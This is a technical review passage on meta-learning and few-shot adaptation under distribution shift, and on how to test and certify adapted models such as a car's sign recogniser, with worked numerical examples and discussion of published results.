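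The stated uncertainty also needs care. Garnelo and colleagues warn that the model's predictions for different context sets need not be consistent with one another. This is because the model multiplies the separate probabilities of several outputs to get their joint probability, as defined in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026). This treats the stopping distance at one speed as containing no further information about the distance at another. Yet if the car observes the first distance and adds it to the context set, the prediction for the second usually changes. For example, if the model gives a 1% chance of overshooting a limit at each of two speeds, the product gives a 0.01% chance of overshooting at both. The true chance could be close to 1% if both errors would come from the same wrong guess about the road surface.

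Averaging also discards the number of examples. Ten identical measurements give the same $r$ as one, and so the same standard deviation, although they are better evidence.

### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

A car on a foggy road receives plenty of images but no labels. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) adapts the network to such images using a second task that needs no human labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. The network learns both tasks during training. In use, it takes gradient steps on the second task for each new image before making the real prediction. The paper reports substantial improvements under distribution shift and no loss on the original data, even against a strong baseline that also trained on both tasks but kept its weights fixed afterwards. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*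 (2022) replaces the rotation task with filling in hidden parts of the image. Its motivation is that robustness trained for one kind of shift, such as image noise, often does not carry over to another.

Reducing the loss on the invented task doesn't always reduce the loss on the real one. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ that starts at 0, and its real loss is $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is initially 0.5. The invented task's loss has the same shape. If its optimum is also at 1, one step of size 0.5 cuts the real loss to 0.125. If its optimum is at $-1$, the same step raises the real loss to 1.125. Without labels, the car can measure only the loss on the invented task, which falls by three quarters in both cases.

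In the online version, each image's update carries over to the next image, which assumes that the shift stays the same or changes smoothly. Fog that thickens over several minutes might satisfy this assumption, but driving into a tunnel would not.

Unlike test-time training, *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020) includes the adaptation step in training. The model adapts to an unlabelled batch from one set of conditions, and the labels are used only afterwards, to score the adapted model. The model therefore learns adaptations that help with the real task, at least in the training conditions.

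### A new task from outside the training distribution

The central assumption of all these methods is that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Netanyahu and colleagues write that meta-learning commonly assumes the test distribution is known during training.

To see what happens when the assumption fails, give each task the loss $(\theta-c)^2/2$, and let the training tasks have $c=-1$ and $c=1$. With one gradient step of size 0.5, MAML's best starting point is $\theta=0$. The step moves the weight halfway to $c$, so it always cuts the loss to a quarter:

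| Task | Loss before adaptation | Loss after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| $c=-1$ or $c=1$ (training) | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| $c=5$ (new) | 12.5 | 3.125 |

Adaptation reduces the loss by the same proportion on the new task as on the old ones. But the loss on the new task starts 25 times higher, so it also ends 25 times higher. A validator therefore has to check the loss after adaptation, because looking only at the relative improvement would miss the problem.

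More steps would help here. Four steps bring the loss at $c=5$ down to 0.05. But real tasks do not reveal $c$, and the model has to estimate it from the support set. Suppose the support set contains one example, which shows $c$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected losses are then:

| Task | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| $c=-1$ or $c=1$ | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| $c=5$ | 3.25 | 0.49 |

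On familiar tasks, stopping after one step is better because the starting point reflects where $c$ is likely to be, and staying close to it limits the effect of noise. On the new task, the same starting point is misleading, so the model should move further from it. The right number of steps depends on whether the task is familiar, and a single noisy example gives limited evidence about that.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments with photographs show the effect in real networks. With five classes and five examples of each, their MAML network classified 64.0% of bird photographs correctly after training on other birds, but only 53.0% after training on miniImageNet's general photographs. On scenes, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 59.1%. On miniImageNet, it fell from 60.9% to 41.6% when the training tasks contained only birds. Fine-tuning to each task did not make MAML consistently better than prototypes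 under shift. MAML was 3 percentage points ahead when both were trained on birds and tested on general photographs, but 7 points behind on scenes.

Jiang and colleagues' own method adds a penalty during training when different tasks would pull the starting weights in different directions. It scored 57.3%, 69.2% and 44.2% on the three shifted tests, better than MAML on each. It also beat MAML without any shift, so only part of the gain is robustness. Its score fell 23 points in the shift from birds to general photographs, compared with 19 for MAML.

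### Training on the hardest tasks

Averages can hide tasks on which adaptation fails. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, therefore minimise the *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over the worst share of tasks. If $\ell$ is a task's loss after adaptation and the worst share is $1-\alpha$ (this $\alpha$ is not the step size), then

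$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\xi}\left\{\xi+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell-\xi,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

Suppose ten tasks have losses of 1 through 10. With $\alpha=0.7$, the conditional value at risk is the average of the worst three losses, 8, 9 and 10, which is 9. The formula gives the same result with the threshold $\xi=7$, since $7+(1+2+3)/(0.3\times10)=9$. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary average, and $\alpha$ close to 1 gives the loss on the single worst task. In training, the team draws a batch of tasks, adapts the model to each, and updates the starting weights using only the fraction $1-\alpha$ of tasks with the highest losses.

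They compared this with ordinary MAML and with an earlier method that optimises for the worst task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when each test task has one labelled example per class. The character tasks have 20 classes each, from unseen alphabets, and the photograph tasks have five classes each, from miniImageNet.

| Training minimises | Characters, average | Characters, worst | Photographs, average | Photographs, worst |
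|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (MAML) | 67.6 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 44.7 |
| Worst task's loss | 74.3 | 58.4 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| Loss on the worst half | 74.6 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 47.1 |

Focusing on hard tasks also raised the average, which suggests that part of ordinary training goes to tasks the model can already do. Accuracy on the worst alphabet was still below 60% under every method. The photographs were divided into only four test tasks, so the worst result there is the worst of four.

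In another test, closer to distribution shift, the team fitted sine waves from a few points. Training used many easy waves and a few difficult ones, while the test covered the whole range. With ten points per wave, the average squared error was 0.66 for MAML, 0.77 for worst-task training and 0.54 for training on the worst 30%. With five points, worst-task training had a lower maximum error (2.28 against 2.91) but a higher average (1.09 against 0.89).

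The amplitudes and phases of these test waves were within the training range. Only how often they occurred changed, as in label shift. If the training tasks are $c=-1$ and $c=1$, the best starting point is $\theta=0$ however much weight the worse task gets, so the loss at $c=5$ stays at 3.125. The method needs some difficult tasks in the training data. Suppose one training task in ten has $c=5$ and the others are split equally between $-1$ and 1. Minimising the average loss gives $\theta=0.5$ and a loss of 2.53 at $c=5$. Minimising the worst loss gives $\theta=2$, which lowers the loss at $c=5$ to 1.125 but raises the loss at $c=-1$ from 0.28 to 1.125.

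### Robust training for system identification

Control engineers need a model of a machine before they can design a controller for it. Estimating that model from measurements is called system identification. In *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification*, Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2025) use in-context learning for this task. Their transformer reads 400 measured inputs and outputs of an unknown system, then predicts its output for a new input sequence, 100 time steps ahead. They call this zero-shot because the weights do not change, but the 400 measurements are labelled examples.

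The team trained the model on random simulated systems, each with a nonlinear part between two linear parts, using white noise as input. For robust training, they generated 80 systems at each step and updated the model using only the 32 with the highest loss. They tested the model on the same kind of system with white noise and with two kinds of input not used in training: a *multisine* (a sum of many sine waves) and a signal that jumps randomly between two values. The table shows the root-mean-square error over 20,000 test systems, on a scale where the output's standard deviation is 1.

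| Training | Steps | Hours | White noise | Multisine | Random two-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.7 million | 17 | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.232 |
| Standard | 1.22 million | 29 | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.342 |
| Standard | 1.75 million | 40 | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
| Worst 32 of 80 | 0.7 million | 29 | 0.070 | 0.130 | 0.223 |

The most important result is in the three rows for standard training, where the error on familiar white-noise inputs kept falling as training went on, while the error on the two-valued signal rose by more than half. An engineer who watched only the white-noise error would have kept training and made the model worse on the two-valued signal. Testing with the multisine would not have revealed the problem, because that error fell too. Rufolo and colleagues attribute this to *meta-overfitting*, in which the model memorises its training tasks instead of learning how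 to learn.

They present robust training as the remedy, but the evidence is weaker than the last two rows suggest. After the same number of steps, robust training was only slightly better than standard training on the two-valued signal (0.223 against 0.232). The large difference comes from comparing it with a much longer run of standard training. The team reports no equally long run of robust training, so they haven't shown that it prevents meta-overfitting. Stopping standard training early would have given most of the benefit on this signal, though with some loss of performance under familiar conditions.

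The share of worst systems used for training also matters. Learning from the worst 32 of 160 systems reduced the average error on the hardest 40% of the two-valued tests from 0.547 to 0.492, but raised the average over all the two-valued tests from 0.223 to 0.252. On measurements from a real electronic circuit, robust training with the worst 32 of 80 lowered the error by about 10% for a multisine input, but made almost no difference for a signal whose strength grew beyond the range of the circuit's training measurements.

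### Preparing for several sizes of shift

If engineers expect tasks from outside the training range, they can invent some and train on them. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) does this for simulated robots that have to find a hidden goal. An ordinary meta-trained robot learns to search where the training goals were. If a new goal lies slightly further out, the robot may never look there, so it gets no reward to adapt from.

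Their analysis of a simplified search problem shows the downside of preparing for this. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and training used only 50 of them. In each episode the robot visits one goal, and the expected number of episodes until it finds the right one is 1 divided by the probability of visiting it. The best search strategy visits each goal with a probability proportional to the square root of how likely it is to be the right one.

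| Robot prepared for | Episodes to find a training goal | Episodes to find another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals only | 50 | never finds it |
| Up to 10% other goals | 67 | 200 |
| All goals equally likely | 100 | 100 |

Preparing for a larger shift than occurs therefore makes the robot slower, and preparing for too small a shift can make it fail. Ajay and colleagues avoid choosing the size of shift in advance. They train a model of the task distribution to generate tasks increasingly different from the original ones, and train one search-and-adapt strategy for each size of shift. In the new conditions, the robot tries the strategies, uses the more successful ones more often, and eventually settles on one.

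They tested this on tasks such as steering a four-legged robot to a goal. Training goals were up to 0.5 units away, and test goals were in rings up to 0.7 units away. In other tests, an object was up to twice as far away as in training, or the wind reached 0.09, compared with at most 0.05 in training. The method did at least as well as three existing methods in every test. Its lead grew with the size of the shift, although its own performance also fell.

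Choosing a strategy took 250 rounds of trials in the new conditions. On one of the tasks, the method needed 30,000 time steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning needed more than a million. But a real vehicle could not safely go through 250 rounds of trial and error. The method also assumes that the shift stays fixed during these trials and that the imagined tasks resemble the real ones. To extrapolate the wind, for example, the team built in the knowledge that wind adds a constant term to the robot's motion.

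The results also depended on the shape of the shift. When the team trained each strategy on a separate ring of goals, the robot succeeded almost every time on test goals from single rings. This variant did no better than the ordinary method on test goals from whole discs, which included the original training area.

### Does it beat ordinary training?

Most of these experiments compare one meta-learning method with another. A developer also needs to know whether meta-learning is better than training one model on all the available data and using it without adaptation.

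*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined domain generalisation, in which the model gets no data from the new conditions. It introduced DomainBed, a test bed of seven image datasets, and used it to compare 14 training methods, some based on meta-learning, with the same tuning effort for each. None beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including the animal-camera and tumour images that Singh and colleagues later used. Accuracy fell substantially in the new conditions, and the existing methods tested for handling shift did not close the gap.

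These results do not carry over directly to MAML, which gets labelled examples from the new task. When the training tasks are $c=-1$ and $c=1$, the best fixed model is $\theta=0$, with a loss of 0.5, and one gradient step from there cuts the loss to 0.125. Ordinary training also finds $\theta=0$, so one step of fine-tuning gives the same loss. The gain comes from the labelled examples, and meta-learning adds to it only if it finds a better starting point than ordinary training does, as in the example with tasks A and B. A fair comparison must therefore give both models the same support set.

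More recently, Rufolo and colleagues compared the robust transformer with a conventional method that learns each system from scratch. They gave the conventional method the correct structure of the system and fitted it to the 400 measurements by least squares. On 2,000 familiar test systems, its median error was 0.023, about half the transformer's 0.045. But its average error was 0.289, against the transformer's 0.070, because the fitting sometimes failed badly. In this case, meta-learning gave more reliable but somewhat less precise results. The comparison used white-noise inputs, so it does not show which method copes better with shift.

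### A walking robot and a drone in the wind

The most convincing evidence for meta-learned adaptation comes from two experiments on real machines. In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (2021), Ashish Kumar, Fu and colleagues trained a walking policy for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, varying the friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. At first, the policy received these properties directly, compressed into eight numbers. The team then trained a second network to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's movements and commands over the last half second. If the legs slip, for example, the estimate changes and the robot walks differently. On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy issues commands a hundred times a second, with all weights fixed.

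The robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure in the trials. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% when going down stairs on a hiking trail. The simulator had contained neither sinking ground nor stairs. The results are impressive for a robot without a camera, but the 70% success rate shows that fast adaptation does not make every new condition safe.

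O'Connell, Shi and colleagues tested adaptation in the air in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022). Wind pushes a drone off course with a force that depends on the drone's state $x$ and the wind $w$. They split this force into two parts:

$$f(x,w)\approx\phi(x)\,a(w)$$

The network $\phi$ is the same for all winds, while the coefficients $a$ are specific to the current one. The team trained $\phi$ on 12 minutes of flight data, in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. In flight, the controller keeps updating only $a$, using both the drone's distance from its planned path and the error in the predicted force. In a wind tunnel at up to 12.1 metres per second, about twice the strongest training wind, the drone followed its path with substantially smaller errors than it did under conventional nonlinear and adaptive controllers.

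Both machines have an advantage over a car's sign recogniser, which usually gets no correction when it misreads a sign. A drone can measure how far the wind has pushed it, so it receives a new correct answer at every moment and can keep taking steps towards a distant $c$.

Neural-Fly also has a stability proof, which shows that if the planned path is smooth enough, the tracking error shrinks exponentially until it is within a fixed limit. That limit grows with the measurement noise, with the size of the coefficients $a$ and how fast they change, and with the part of the wind force that $\phi(x)a$ cannot represent with any $a$. The proof assumes all of these are bounded. Engineers can estimate the noise in advance, but for a wind the drone has never flown in, they must either measure the unrepresented force in that wind or bound it with a separate aerodynamic argument.

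## Why testing the base model does not cover the adapted one

Neural-Fly's stability proof covers the controller while it adapts. A sign recogniser usually comes with much weaker evidence, such as an error rate that engineers measured before adaptation. Whether that rate still applies afterwards depends on what they tested.

### Four things to test

The adapted model is $m_S=A(\theta,S)$, where $\theta$ denotes the base model's weights, $S$ the support set and $A$ the adaptation procedure. Engineers can test any of these four.

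| Under test | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model $\theta$ | Error rate on British signs | How the recogniser behaves after adaptation |
| Support set $S$ | A second person checks the five French pictures and their labels | Whether the procedure makes good use of them |
| Adaptation procedure $A$ | Error rates after adapting from many different support sets | Whether the next support set will be one of the bad ones |
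| Adapted model $m_S$ | Error rate on French signs after adapting from these five pictures | What happens with any other support set |

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's failure rate in terms of its *operational profile*, the probability $O(x)$ of meeting each input $x$ in use. For an adapted model, their definition becomes

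$$r(S)=\sum_x O(x)\,\mathbf 1[m_S(x)\neq f(x)]$$

where $f(x)$ is the right answer and the last factor is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. At a border, all three ingredients can change. Adaptation replaces the model, the new roads have a different mix of signs and weather, and the right answer for a 50 sign is now in kilometres per hour. A test of the base model in Britain estimated this sum with the old version of all three.

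Whether testing covers the adapted model also depends on when adaptation happens. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides development into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Further training of an existing model belongs to the learning stage, so verification covers the result. Updating a system in operation belongs to the deployment stage, which comes after verification. The verification team therefore receives the adapted model if the maker fine-tunes the recogniser at the factory, but has tested only the base model if the car runs the same five gradient steps in France.

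### Which evidence survives adaptation

Developers would like to validate a general-purpose network once and then fine-tune it for many tasks. In their 2024 survey, Ullrich and colleagues call this approach impractical and insufficient. They argue that fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore redefines the network's behaviour, so all earlier proofs and validations become obsolete.

In the toy model of fine-tuning from an earlier section, the two weights were equal before training, so a verifier could have proved that the model treats a stop sign in fog the same as one in daylight. Training on daylight pictures then made the weights unequal, so the proof, though correct for the old weights, does not apply to the new ones.

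The survey's argument applies only when adaptation changes the weights, but new class names or a new prompt can change the behaviour of a model with frozen weights. The survey acknowledges elsewhere that runtime data influence the behaviour of recurrent networks and transformers. Its argument also rules out too much evidence, since some of it does not depend on what the adaptation changed.

Limits enforced outside the model are the clearest case. Suppose separate software caps the car's speed at 130 km/h whatever the recogniser outputs. The proof that the car will not exceed 130 does not depend on the recogniser, so it holds for every support set. But the cap does not stop the car from driving at 80 when the recogniser misreads a 30 sign as an 80. A tighter cap, such as the limit stored in a map, would catch that error but leave the recogniser less to decide. Ullrich and colleagues describe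 the same trade-off in their 2025 paper on control theory and AI safety. Methods that restrict an AI system, or replace it with a conventional one when it crosses a safety threshold, work for many kinds of system but limit what the AI can do. They add that switching to backup software does not help if the backup relies on equally degraded data, as it would if both used a camera with the same dirty lens.

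Evidence about unchanged parts can also remain valid. In their 2026 article on autonomous driving, Ullrich and colleagues explain that if the interfaces between a car's software modules are fixed, engineers can update one module without verifying the whole system again, provided the new module meets its specification. The evidence for the brake controller therefore remains valid after an update to the sign recogniser, but engineers still have to show that the adapted recogniser meets its specification. Ullrich and colleagues also warn that this modular approach reaches its limits when modules depend on each other in a circle. For example, perception may inform a prediction that in turn directs perception. Such a loop can misbehave even when every value passed between its modules is permissible.

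The same applies inside a network with a frozen embedding. Suppose a verifier has proved that camera noise moves an embedded picture by at most 0.4 along the line used earlier for stop and yield signs. With the boundary at 5, noise cannot change the label of a query at 5.5. If a new support set moves the boundary to 5.7, the bound of 0.4 still holds, but the query is now 0.2 from the boundary, so noise could change its label. The verifier can reuse the difficult proof about the embedding and only has to recalculate the distance to the boundary.

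If adaptation changes the weights only slightly, some of the base model's answers are also guaranteed to stay the same. Suppose the last layer computes a score $w\cdot f(x)$, whose sign decides between two classes. Changing $w$ by $\Delta$ changes the score by at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert$. If these lengths are at most 0.01 and 10, the score moves by at most 0.1, so every query that scored further than 0.1 from zero keeps its label. Changes to earlier layers are harder to bound. If each of ten later layers can double a disturbance, the bound grows by a factor of 1,024. The next section covers methods for re-using proofs. A guarantee of this kind shows only that the old behaviour is preserved, which is hazardous when that behaviour is wrong for the new setting, as it is when a British recogniser reads a French 50.

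In practice, the biggest loss from adaptation is that engineers can no longer rely on the base model's test results. The National Academies point out that formal methods certify robustness only against narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. Once the model is adapted, its measured error rates and confidence calibration may no longer hold. Recalibrating takes comparatively little data, according to the National Academies, but the data must be as close as possible to what the system will encounter in use.

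### Static, non-stationary and dynamic systems

How much a validator has to retest depends on when new information can reach the system. The 2025 paper by Ullrich and colleagues divides AI systems into three classes according to how their input-output relation, $P(Y\mid X)$, can change over time $t$. In a *static* system it never changes:

$$P(Y\mid X)_{t+1}=P(Y\mid X)_t$$

The object detector YOLO is one of their examples. Testers can run the queries in any order, and the results remain valid as long as the system does not change.

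In a *non-stationary* system the relation depends on the current input, and the system has no memory:

$$P(Y\mid X)_t=f_{\mathrm{ns}}(X_t)$$

The paper puts conditional neural processes and ordinary transformers in this class. Their input $X_t$ includes both the query and the context, such as a set of labelled examples. Testers have to vary both, but they can run each test separately because earlier use doesn't affect the result.

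A *dynamic* system has an internal memory $h_t$, which every input updates:

$$P(Y\mid X)_{t+1}=f_{\mathrm{dyn}}\big(P(Y\mid X)_t,h_t\big),\qquad h_{t+1}=g(h_t,X_t)$$

Recurrent networks are the standard example of a system that testers cannot analyse apart from its history. If a recogniser stores the last ten signs it processed, and there are 20 kinds of sign, then $20^{10}$ different histories, or about ten trillion, can precede the same query.

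Ullrich and colleagues class few-shot learning among static systems because it aims for one general input-output relation that also works on unseen data. This is a fair description of a single adapted model, since the same picture always gets the same answer once engineers have installed the prototypes for a new sign. But a new support set creates a different function, as in the earlier example of the foggy stop sign.

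The placing also conflicts with the paper's own examples. Conditional neural processes and matching networks, a classic few-shot method, both read labelled examples along with the query. If the examples count as part of the input for one, they should for the other. As with prompts, it makes more sense to classify a few-shot system by where its support set comes from in use:

| Source of the support set | Class | What tests have to vary |
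|---|---|---|
| The maker installs the same set in every car | Static until the next update | Queries |
| A map service sends a set for each region, and the car uses it with every query | Non-stationary | Support sets and queries |
| The car adds its own readings as it drives | Dynamic | Sequences of readings, and queries |

A recogniser that uses a different support set for each region becomes a new, untested function whenever a region is added, so a developer who treats it as static will wrongly think that one round of tests is enough.

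### Robustness, sensitivity and stability

The same 2025 paper proposes three properties that developers could specify and test. *Robustness* means that certain circumstances must not change the behaviour. For any two circumstances $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ within ranges that the developers have stated,

$$P_{\gamma_1}(Y\mid X)=P_{\gamma_2}(Y\mid X)$$

For the sign recogniser, the stated range could be any fog with at least 200 metres of visibility. The formula's requirement depends on the meaning of $X$. If $X$ is the camera image, a network with fixed weights and no context always passes, because identical pixels produce identical outputs. The requirement is useful only if $X$ is the sign itself, seen once clearly and once through fog. Exact equality is then too strict, because a recogniser that gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 in clear air and 0.97 in light fog would fail,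 so engineers would have to add a tolerance. Accuracy must also be tested alongside robustness, since a British recogniser that takes every French 50 to mean 80 km/h, in any weather, would meet the robustness requirement while misreading the signs.

*Sensitivity* means that other circumstances must change the behaviour by a stated amount. Ullrich and colleagues measure the change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

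$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

If a circumstance $\lambda$ changes by $\delta$, and $\delta$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the divergence between the outputs before and after must satisfy

$$(\alpha-\epsilon)\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}<D_{\mathrm{KL}}<(\alpha+\epsilon)\,\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the required response and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

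For example, suppose a recogniser classifies a 50 sign as 80, 50 or 130 km/h. The circumstance is the country, with 0 for Britain and 1 for France, and $\tau=0.5$, so $\delta/\tau=2$. The recogniser gives 80 a probability of 0.98 in Britain and 50 a probability of 0.98 in France, with 0.01 for each of the other options. The divergence between the two distributions is about 4.45. With $\alpha=2.22$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the permitted range is 4.24 to 4.64, so the recogniser passes.

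If the maker improves the recogniser so that the right answer gets 0.998 in both countries and each of the others gets 0.001, the divergence rises to about 6.9 and the better recogniser fails. But a recogniser that gives 130 a probability of 0.98 in France has a divergence of 4.45 and passes. The formula limits only how much the output changes, regardless of what it changes to.

It also works poorly for quantities that vary smoothly. Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance as a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. If a change in road friction moves the mean by $d$, the divergence is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. When the friction changes twice as much and the mean moves in proportion, the divergence quadruples, but the permitted range only doubles. With a tolerance of 10%, this sensible model can pass only for friction changes within 10% of one particular size. A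 requirement on the mean would avoid the problem.

Both properties apply to fog. Light fog should not change the recogniser's answer, but dense fog should lower its confidence, so developers have to specify the fog density at which the second requirement replaces the first.

*Stability* applies to dynamic systems, and its purpose is to make changes in behaviour die down after a disturbance. Let $D[t]$ be the divergence between the input-output relations at times $t$ and $t-1$. Except at moments when circumstances change, the paper requires

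$$D[t+1]-D[t]\le 0$$

This keeps the changes from growing but does not make them shrink. For example, after crossing into France, a recogniser with a memory could give 80 km/h a probability of 0.9 and 50 km/h a probability of 0.1, then swap the two probabilities at every step. Each swap has the same divergence, about 1.76, so $D[t+1]-D[t]$ is always zero, and the recogniser counts as stable even though it never settles on a speed limit. A stricter condition could require each change to be at most, say, half as large as the one before, which would reduce the divergence from 1.76 to 0.0017 or less in ten steps, but the recogniser could still settle on the wrong limit.

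Ullrich and colleagues illustrate the properties with driving tasks but leave implementing and evaluating them to future research, and no later experiment seems to have tested them. The formulas need correcting before anyone could use them as acceptance criteria. Still, the approach requires developers to write down which circumstances should affect the output and over what range, and a separate test team could check that list.

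### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose the adapted recogniser must misread fewer than 1 sign in 1,000. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more gets $n$ independent queries right with a probability of at most $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5%:

$$0.999^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

About 3,000 queries without a failure are therefore enough for one adapted model. If the maker adapts the recogniser once, tests the result and installs it in every car, nothing more is needed for this requirement. (For a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, the figure would be about 3 billion.)

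If cars adapt in the field and nobody tests the results, the maker needs evidence about the adaptation procedure itself. Suppose the maker wants to show that at most 1% of adaptations are bad, where a bad adaptation produces a model that misreads at least 1 sign in 1,000. The same formula, with 0.99 in place of 0.999, gives 299 independent adaptations. Each needs 2,995 queries, so the maker must run close to 900,000 queries without a failure.

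This slightly overstates what the test shows, because a bad adaptation can pass its 2,995 queries by luck, with a probability of up to 5%. If a share $q$ of adaptations is bad, a randomly chosen one passes with a probability of at most $1-0.95q$. Setting

$$(1-0.95q)^{299}=0.05$$

gives $q\approx1.05\%$. To get back to 1%, the maker needs 314 adaptations and about 940,000 queries.

Testing more adaptations with fewer queries each takes fewer pictures overall. With 1,000 queries per adaptation, 473 adaptations support the same claim, or 473,000 queries in total. If each support set has five pictures of each of ten signs, the 159 extra adaptations add about 8,000 support pictures, but the test needs about 467,000 fewer query pictures.

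To have an even chance of getting through 900,000 queries without a failure, the procedure must produce models that fail on average less than once in 1.3 million queries, a rate about 1,300 times lower than the limit of 1 in 1,000. By comparison, ResNet50, which is 92.6% accurate on the TS-1M signs, would make about one mistake in every 14 pictures. A validator can decide in advance to tolerate some failures, but the test then needs more queries. For a single adapted model, allowing one failure raises the number from 2,995 to about 4,740.

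These figures hold only if the tested adaptations are a random sample of those that will occur in use. Bensalem and colleagues weight each query by its operational profile, and support sets need their own profile. If engineers assemble 299 support sets from carefully lit archive pictures, but local workshops will take theirs with phones in the rain, the 1.05% does not apply to the workshops. The adaptations must also be independent. Drawing 299 support sets from the same 50 pictures would mostly test those 50 pictures, and thousands of frames from one drive past the same sign would be little better than a single query.

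If every adaptation is for a different country, the test is impossible, because it needs 299 adaptations and there are only about 200 countries. A maker could instead draw 299 support sets within France, but the result would hold only for France.

Simulation makes it practical to test many adaptations. Rufolo and colleagues tested their system-identification model on 20,000 simulated systems, far more than the 299 needed here. However, Ullrich and colleagues warn in the 2024 survey that the gap between simulation and reality is itself a risk, and they want a gradual move to real-world validation. A maker who relies on simulated adaptations therefore has to show that they resemble the real ones.

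### Averages and the operational domain

Few-shot benchmarks usually test each adaptation on far fewer queries. Snell and colleagues' miniImageNet result, for example, is an average over 600 tasks with 75 queries each. Even if a model answered all 75 correctly, this would show only that its failure rate was below 3.9%, with 95% confidence. Such benchmarks are suited to comparing methods, but their averages can hide bad adaptations. Suppose that, after adaptation, the recognisers in 99% of cars misread 1 sign in 10,000 and those in the remaining 1% misread 1 in 20. The average failure rate would be about 0.0006, well below 1 in 1,000, despite the much higher rate in that 1% of cars.

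Averaging over driving conditions has the same effect. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations and keep separate evidence for each. Two kinds of rain condition, two of wind and two times of day make eight situations. After $n$ observations in a situation, the uncertainty about whether the component is reliable there is

$$u=\frac{W}{n+W}$$

where $W$ is usually the number of possible outcomes, in this case two (success and failure). Suppose a recogniser has 3,000 observations from calm, dry days and 8 from windy, rainy nights. The uncertainty is 0.0007 for the days and 0.2 for the nights. Pooling the two gives 0.0007 for everything, so the lack of evidence about rainy nights disappears from view. Herd and colleagues applied their method to a YOLOv12 detector trained on driving images, and report that it exposed local weaknesses and gaps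 in the data that a single failure rate had masked.

The method assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant. Adaptation can break this assumption, so engineers should reset the counts to zero after each adaptation unless they can show that the old observations still apply.

The National Academies set a stricter standard than either kind of average. They find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical requirements because their statistical assumptions discount rare events, and conclude that developers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operational domain. They also want lower error rates in scenarios where mistakes do more harm. A procedure that has passed the 900,000-query test does not meet this standard. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each adapt separately, up to about 1,000 could still have a bad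 adaptation, and nobody would know which. The test also doesn't measure accuracy in individual situations. Repeating it in all eight would take about 7.2 million queries, and a support set of five pictures could not contain an example of each.

The maker can avoid field adaptation by preparing a fixed library of adapted models. Testing one model for each of 30 countries in all eight situations would take about 720,000 queries, and every car would then use a tested model. Engineers would still have to verify that the car switches to the right model at the border, and the car would still not recognize a sign that none of the 30 models covers.

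## Statistical and formal guarantees for adapted models

The 900,000-query test treats the adaptation procedure as a black box. Engineers usually know more about the model, such as how many tasks it trained on, how far fine-tuning moved its weights and what each layer computes. Several kinds of guarantee use this knowledge to cover untested tasks or inputs. All of them rest on assumptions that distribution shift can break.

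### PAC-Bayes bounds for meta-learning

A meta-learned model can do well in training and badly on a new task because training covered a finite number of tasks, with a finite number of examples from each (*Meta-Learning without Memorization*, 2019). *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory* (2017) first bounds the error from having few examples per task, then the error from having few tasks. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the bound holds with a stated probability. "Bayes" refers to a comparison between two distributions over the model's weights, one fixed before training and one learned.

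Farid and Majumdar (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, give a version that is easy to read. Suppose meta-training uses $l$ tasks with one support set each, and the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Engineers choose a distribution $P_0$ over starting weights before they see any data, and meta-training turns it into $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss on a new task after adaptation is at most

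$$\frac1l\sum_{i=1}^{l}\hat L_i+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\Vert P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt l/\delta)}{2l}}+\beta$$

Here $\hat L_i$ is the adapted model's average loss on the support set used to adapt it. The square-root term accounts for the limited number of tasks, and $\beta$ for the limited number of examples per task.

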